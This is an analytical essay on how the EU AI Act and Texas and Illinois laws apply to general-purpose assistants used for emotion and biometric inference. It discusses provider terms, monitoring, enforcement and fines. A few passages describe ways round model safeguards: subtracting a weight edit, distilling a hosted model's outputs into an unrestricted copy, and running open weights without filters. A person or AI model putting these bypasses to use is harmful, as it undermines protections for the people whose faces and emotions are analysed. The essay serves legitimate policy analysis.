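Anthropic's rule on emotions is stricter than the AI Act. It would bar a call centre from using Claude to detect angry customers, which the Act allows. OpenAI's rule on emotions doesn't cover customers, though its broader rule against classifying people by biometric data might.

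Anthropic's rule on social scoring seems more lenient than the Act in one respect, because it applies only to scoring without notice or consent. The Act has no such exception, so a landlord can't make an unlawful score lawful by telling applicants about it. Anthropic separately requires a qualified person to review any AI recommendation that ranks rental or job applications, and the applicant must know that AI was involved.

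Google's policy forbids breaking the law, so a recruiter who breaks the EU's ban also breaks Google's terms. But the recruiter wouldn't learn about the ban from the policy, even though ignorance of the law is one of the few causes of misuse that terms can easily fix.

The terms also allow exceptions. OpenAI can approve otherwise forbidden uses for particular partners, and it requires the police to get approval before using its services for law enforcement. Anthropic can agree to different restrictions with some government customers. These exceptions matter most for the ban on live identification, which applies to the police, but no contract can authorise what the Act forbids.

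### Knowing who is asking

The provider may be able to tell a recruiter's request from a worried friend's even when the two look the same, because it has the account details, any standing instructions and often a history of requests. An account in a recruitment firm's name would reveal the recruiter, as would a hundred interview pictures in a week. Only controls around the system can use this information.

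Often, little around the deployed system can be controlled. A recruiter, for example, may use a private account, or an interview tool that a software firm has built on the model. OpenAI requires prior approval for services that let third parties use its models directly, but not for applications that build the models in. OpenAI may therefore know the software firm but not an insurance company whose recruiters use the tool.

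Until November 2022, OpenAI required developers to register their applications in advance, but it then switched to automated and manual monitoring. Reviewing every application would be a huge job now that so many products contain a general-purpose model. Vetting is more practical for a few sensitive uses, and Anthropic already lets some customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. A similar programme could let a maker of tools for blind people use face descriptions that the provider otherwise blocks.

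Vetting users reduces their privacy. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* describes identity checks carried out by Persona, an outside company. People submit an official document and a selfie, and the system turns the selfie into a template of their facial geometry and compares it with the document. Discord had chosen Persona for age checks in February 2026 and dropped it after users objected. A provider that used such checks to enforce limits on biometric AI would have to collect biometric data from its own users. It still wouldn't learn what they planned to use the AI for, because a passport doesn't show whether its owner is, for example, a recruiter.

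Monitoring can reveal more about purpose, particularly when the provider considers many requests together. Suppose a detector flags 30% of recruiters' requests about candidates' moods and 1% of everyone else's requests, and one user in 1,000 is such a recruiter. If a million users send one request each, the detector flags

1,000 × 0.30 + 999,000 × 0.01 = 300 + 9,990 = 10,290

requests, and only 3% of the flags are right. Now suppose that each user sends 20 requests and the provider investigates accounts with at least three flags. If the flags are independent, it finds about 965 of the 1,000 recruiters and wrongly selects about 1,000 other people. Roughly half the selected accounts now belong to recruiters, which is good enough to justify a closer look but not to suspend anyone automatically.

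In practice the flags wouldn't be independent. A novelist who often describes tense job interviews could set off the detector every day, and a recruiter who never mentions candidates might never set it off. So a person should review the selected accounts, and the account owners need a way to object. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes automated detection and human review, with appeals for people who lose access.

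Providers act against accounts on a large scale. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, but that total doesn't show how many of the account holders, if any, had used Claude to infer employees' emotions.

The calculation also shows why monitoring conflicts with privacy. To find the recruiters, the provider had to examine 20 requests from each of a million people, nearly all of whom had done nothing wrong. Some would have asked about a partner's mood or a sick parent's face, or uploaded pictures from a confidential meeting. The people in those pictures hadn't agreed to the upload or the monitoring. The provider would also have to link each person's requests over time and guess their occupation, which is a form of profiling.

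The European Commission's position is that monitoring for misuse should not become general monitoring of deployers. One good reason is that a provider inspecting everything an employer did with a system would also learn a lot about the employer's staff and business.

A provider can monitor some use of its system without inspecting everything. It could have a detector count suspicious requests without keeping the pictures, and let staff read conversations only after a complaint or repeated flags. It could also focus on customers whose purpose it already knows, such as firms that sell interview software. Checking whether those firms instruct the model to report candidates' moods would involve far fewer people than searching everyone's chats.

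### When the weights run elsewhere

An employer that downloads an open-weights model chooses which pictures and instructions to give it. The employer can leave out the output filter and doesn't need an account that someone else has to approve. The licence may still forbid using the model to read employees' emotions, but the publisher can't see how the employer uses it and can't cut off access. A company that hosts open models for others can restore these controls, but an employer can avoid them by running the model on its own machines.

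The edit that Zhang and colleagues made would stay in the weights, since it doesn't depend on the provider's servers. But it consists of adding *c* × *v*, and somebody who worked out *v* and *c* could subtract it. Finding the direction *v* took a few thousand example sentences and no training, so a competent engineer wouldn't find this a serious obstacle.

Another option is to protect the photo instead of the model. *PrivMark* makes small changes to a photo's pixels that push a model's internal state towards leaving out personal traits and refusing questions about them. The photo's owner can do this before posting it, and the changes stay in the photo whichever model someone uses. They reduced mentions of personal traits by up to 86% when the researchers had designed them for the model being tested. On other models, the reduction was about 43% for the open model InternVL3, 20–26% for GPT-4o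 and only 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Random noise alone achieved a 13% reduction on GPT-4o.

This might help someone who worries about strangers analysing their holiday photos, but not a job candidate, because the employer makes the recording and can give the model the original. The method also works only on still images, and the researchers acknowledge that someone who knows about the changes might be able to counteract them.

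A customer can also copy a model's ability without obtaining its weights. A firm could ask a hosted assistant to judge the emotions in thousands of faces, then train its own small model on the answers. OpenAI warns that training on its models' outputs "can transfer capabilities without carrying those safeguards over", and forbids customers from using those outputs to train substitutes for its models. Anthropic forbids training on Claude's outputs without permission. Either company could notice the firm while it was still collecting answers, because thousands of similar requests about faces are unusual. Once the firm has trained its own model, closing its account won't stop the emotion detector from working.

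## Who enforces the bans, and how would a breach be found?

A provider can close the account of an employer who uses its assistant to read candidates' moods, but it can't fine the employer or inspect the employer's offices, as public authorities can. Those authorities have had the power to enforce the AI Act's bans only since 2 August 2026, and by early December no penalty under Article 5 was publicly known.

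### Which authority is responsible

National authorities supervise most AI systems, but only the European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Each country has to name a market surveillance authority, which checks systems once they are on the market and can demand documents, evaluate the systems and impose fines. Countries had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only 8 of the 27 countries.

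In 2026 the European Parliament and Council transferred responsibility for many general-purpose systems to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI. With some exceptions, the AI Office is now solely responsible for any system whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It is also responsible for systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Its responsibility covers the providers of these systems, and covers users only if they belong to the same company as the provider.

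The AI Office supervises OpenAI as the supplier of ChatGPT, while a Munich recruitment firm that uses ChatGPT on its candidates answers to the German authorities. A software firm that rents a model and builds an interview tool on it also normally answers to a national authority.

Data protection authorities can also act, without having to show that Article 5 covers a practice, because they enforce the GDPR. It allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In 2022, Hungary's authority fined a bank 250 million forints, then more than €600,000, for using AI to detect emotions in recorded customer calls. Article 5 wouldn't forbid that even now, because customers aren't employees.

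The police must notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority each time they use live face recognition in a public place. These notifications create a record, but it leaves out any use that the police keep secret.

### The fines

The maximum fine for breaking a ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of general-purpose models that neglect their separate duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3%, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. The lower maximum applies to failures such as not documenting a model properly. The Commission can also fine a provider just for refusing a request for information, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. A laboratory that runs its own assistant could face either maximum, depending on what it did wrong.

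The maximum fine rises steeply once a company outgrows the small and medium-sized category, because companies in that category are capped at the lower of the two amounts. A medium-sized company with a turnover of €40 million faces a maximum fine of €2.8 million for a banned practice. The European Parliament and Council extended the lower cap to companies that have just outgrown the category, but only for lesser breaches, not for the bans. A company with a turnover of €60 million that has just outgrown it could therefore in theory be fined €35 million for a banned practice, more than half its turnover. An authority is very unlikely to impose that much, because fines must be proportionate.

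The AI Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses an inspection or ignores an order. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €5 million a day.

### The record so far

No authority appears to have penalised anyone under Article 5. Reports of such fines in early 2026 are suspect, because the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), from May, says the rules on enforcing the bans would apply only from August. Member states were still naming their authorities at the time, and told the Commission that they lacked concrete cases to judge how well the bans worked.

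Since August, authorities have begun to ask questions. Denmark's digital agency announced in September that it had finished its first checks for banned practices, which covered telemarketing and other industries (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, but these concerned the duties of model providers, not the bans. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that the Commission has questioned Google, Apple and Meta about nudifier apps, which do fall under a ban.

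Four months is a short time to investigate a company, hear its defence and fine it, so the lack of penalties doesn't show that companies are obeying the bans. The AI Office has five years to act, counted from the end of the breach if the breach was continuing. It can close a case without a fine by making a company's promises legally binding. It must publish these decisions and name the company, so outsiders can follow them.

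### A manager with twelve interview videos

Suppose a manager uploads twelve recorded job interviews to a general assistant and asks which candidates seemed nervous or insincere. She copies the answers into a spreadsheet and rejects nine people. To prove a breach of the emotion ban, an authority has to show that an AI system inferred the candidates' emotions from their faces or voices, not just from their words.

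| Trace | Who holds it | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| The recordings | The employer | The interviews took place |
| The conversation with the assistant | The provider, and the manager or employer | Probably the whole breach |
| Network or payment records | The employer or the manager's bank | Somebody used the assistant |
| The spreadsheet | The employer | Somebody judged the candidates' moods |
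| The rejection letter | The candidate | Almost nothing |

The manager's conversation with the assistant is by far the best evidence, but she may be able to delete her copy in seconds. Without it, the authority might find the word "anxious" in a spreadsheet, but interviewers also write such notes without AI. An inspector could upload the same recording and see whether the assistant describes the candidate as anxious. That would be weak evidence, because the assistant's answers vary, the provider may have changed the model, and the manager may have noticed the candidate's shaking voice herself.

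If the firm pays for the account, its administrators may be able to retrieve the conversation, and the national authority can demand it from them. If the manager used a private account, the firm may have nothing to hand over. The provider may then hold the only copy besides the manager's, and it keeps that copy only until its own rules require deletion.

The division of responsibility is a problem here because the national authority supervises the employer, while the AI Office supervises the provider. A national authority can ask the AI Office to investigate a provider only if it has good reasons to suspect that the provider has broken the Act, and in this case the provider may have done nothing wrong. After a request, the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. The AI Office can order a company to preserve data, but the European Parliament and Council tied this power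 to the systems and companies that the Office supervises. It is unclear whether the Office could use the power to help a national authority pursue an employer.

Someone also has to report the breach. Article 85 of the Act, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces, lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, victim or not, complain to a market surveillance authority. But the candidates know only that they didn't get the job. A candidate could use the GDPR to request the data the firm holds about her, which should include her row of the spreadsheet. Few will think of this, and the firm's reply might not mention AI.

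A colleague who saw the manager's screen, an IT administrator or a staff representative is a more likely source. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers. These could help someone who knows about a provider's failings, but a complaint about this manager's firm should go to the national authority.

A low chance of discovery weakens even a very large fine. Imagine that the assistant saves the firm €500 worth of the manager's time, and that one such breach in 10,000 leads to a fine. For the expected fine to exceed the saving, the fine would have to be more than

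€500 × 10,000 = €5 million.

If the firm has a turnover of €20 million, the law caps its fine at €1.4 million. The authorities would have to catch at least one breach in 2,800 for even the maximum fine to outweigh the saving. Managers don't calculate like this, and many will obey the ban once they know about it. A higher chance of discovery would do more to deter the others than a higher maximum fine.

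A firm that sells software for judging candidates' moods is much easier to catch, and an inspector can use its customer list to find the employers that bought the software.

### What regulators can test themselves

The European Commission can examine general-purpose models far more closely than outside researchers can. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. This access can match what the provider's own employees have, or exceed it if the evaluation requires. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the evaluation. This is sensible, because a provider that saw the test questions could fix only the model's answers to them.

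Evaluators with access to the weights could run the retraining tests that outsiders can't. But this access is meant for checking the duties of model providers and investigating large-scale risks, not for enforcing Article 5. The AI Office has a separate power to order access and explanations for the systems it supervises, and it can appoint outside experts to help.

The cheapest way to test an assistant is through an ordinary account, which requires no special access. The EU's general rules on market surveillance let authorities obtain products under a cover identity, so an inspector could pose as a recruiter and upload a staged interview. A few hundred such requests would show how readily the assistant judges candidates' moods, but not whether any real recruiter has asked it to. Whether a provider has breached the ban on sexual deepfakes depends partly on its safeguards, so the same kind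 of testing could produce direct evidence of a breach.

Enforcement staff are scarce. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In the Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), AI Founders reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase enforcement staff to 160 by 2030, and expects enforcement to depend on complaints until then. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted criticism of both the pace and the resourcing of enforcement. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office is to receive adequate resources, but the amount is left to the normal budget process.

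Thirty-six people could plausibly test the most widely used assistants every few months, particularly with outside help, but they couldn't check how millions of employers use those assistants. National authorities have to do that, and Germany's Bundesnetzagentur stresses that Article 5 requires assessing each case individually.

### Intent in Texas, collection in Illinois

The bans in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, depend largely on intent. The Act forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, and a discriminatory effect alone doesn't prove that intent. Its rule on sexual deepfakes applies to developers and distributors whose sole intent is to produce or spread such material. Its ban on social scoring binds only government bodies, and the Act doesn't forbid employers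 to use AI to read workers' emotions.

This test is very lenient for general-purpose models, because nobody sets out to build an incidental capability. A provider whose image editor undresses people can break the EU's ban if this was foreseeable and its safeguards were poor. In Texas, the same provider could answer that its editor has many other purposes. The manager with the videos would probably be safe there too, unless she was using the assistant to exclude a protected group. The Texas law is better suited to products built for a forbidden purpose, since advertising and internal messages can reveal what the developer intended.

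Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and a company first gets 60 days to fix a breach. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes the attorney general's October 2026 lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI and its chief executive of breaching consumer protection laws with a general-purpose chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. The allegations don't concern faces or emotions, so the case is unlikely to show how Texas would treat an incidental capability.

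Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, applies when a private company collects biometric data, largely regardless of its purpose. The company must inform people in writing and get their written consent before it collects a voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 each, or $5,000 if the company acted intentionally or recklessly, without proving any further harm. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case about the face recognition it used to suggest names for people in photos.

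The Illinois law covers scans of face geometry but not ordinary photographs. Every model that handles images turns them into numbers, so a lot depends on whether those numbers count as a scan. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that numerical "face signatures" which couldn't identify anyone fell outside the law. The provider of a general assistant could rely on this reasoning, since many such models are poor at telling strangers apart. Claimants could reply that some of the same models recognise celebrities, so their numbers can identify people.

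Illinois might do more for the manager's candidates than the EU does. Since 2020, a separate state law has required employers to tell applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to analyse video interviews recorded at the employer's request. The biometric law also gives lawyers a financial reason to look for breaches. Job applicants have used it to sue HireVue, which sells interview software, and in 2024 a federal judge allowed the case to continue. A thousand applicants could together claim at least $1 million. A candidate who complains under the AI Act gets no share of any fine, and the AI Office's fines go into the EU budget.

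But twelve candidates could claim only $12,000 at the lower rate, which may not interest many lawyers. A test based on whether biometric data is collected also affects harmless uses. An app that helps a blind woman recognise her friends may need to scan each friend's face and therefore get their written consent. The test would not cover an employer who judges workers' moods from a transcript, because the employer collects no biometric data.

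### Should providers or deployers carry the duty?

The argument for putting the duty on providers is largely practical. A small number of companies supply most of the widely used assistants, and they have the engineers and money to build safeguards. A change to one company's model reaches all its customers at once. Providers are also easy to find, unlike a manager with a private account. An authority with few staff will usually achieve more in an hour spent on a provider than in an hour spent on a single employer.

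But only the deployer chooses the use, and the deployer gets the benefit. A provider liable for every recruiter's question would protect itself by refusing the worried friend and the blind user as well, or by watching all its customers much more closely. If the provider alone were liable, the employer would have no legal reason to stop asking. A duty on providers also does little about an employer that runs an open-weights model on its own computers.

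A common principle in the economics of law is to put a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For sexual deepfakes, that is usually the provider, because it can learn most of what it needs to know from the request and the finished picture. The 2026 ban's safeguard requirement therefore falls on the right party.

An employer can easily obey the ban on emotion recognition at work by not asking a model how an employee feels, but the employer also wants the answer and is hard to catch. Legislators could keep the employer responsible for the use while requiring the provider to help prove that it happened, for instance by preserving a particular conversation when a national authority asks. This would take the provider little effort and wouldn't involve monitoring anyone else, but somebody would still have to notice what the employer had done before the conversation was deleted.
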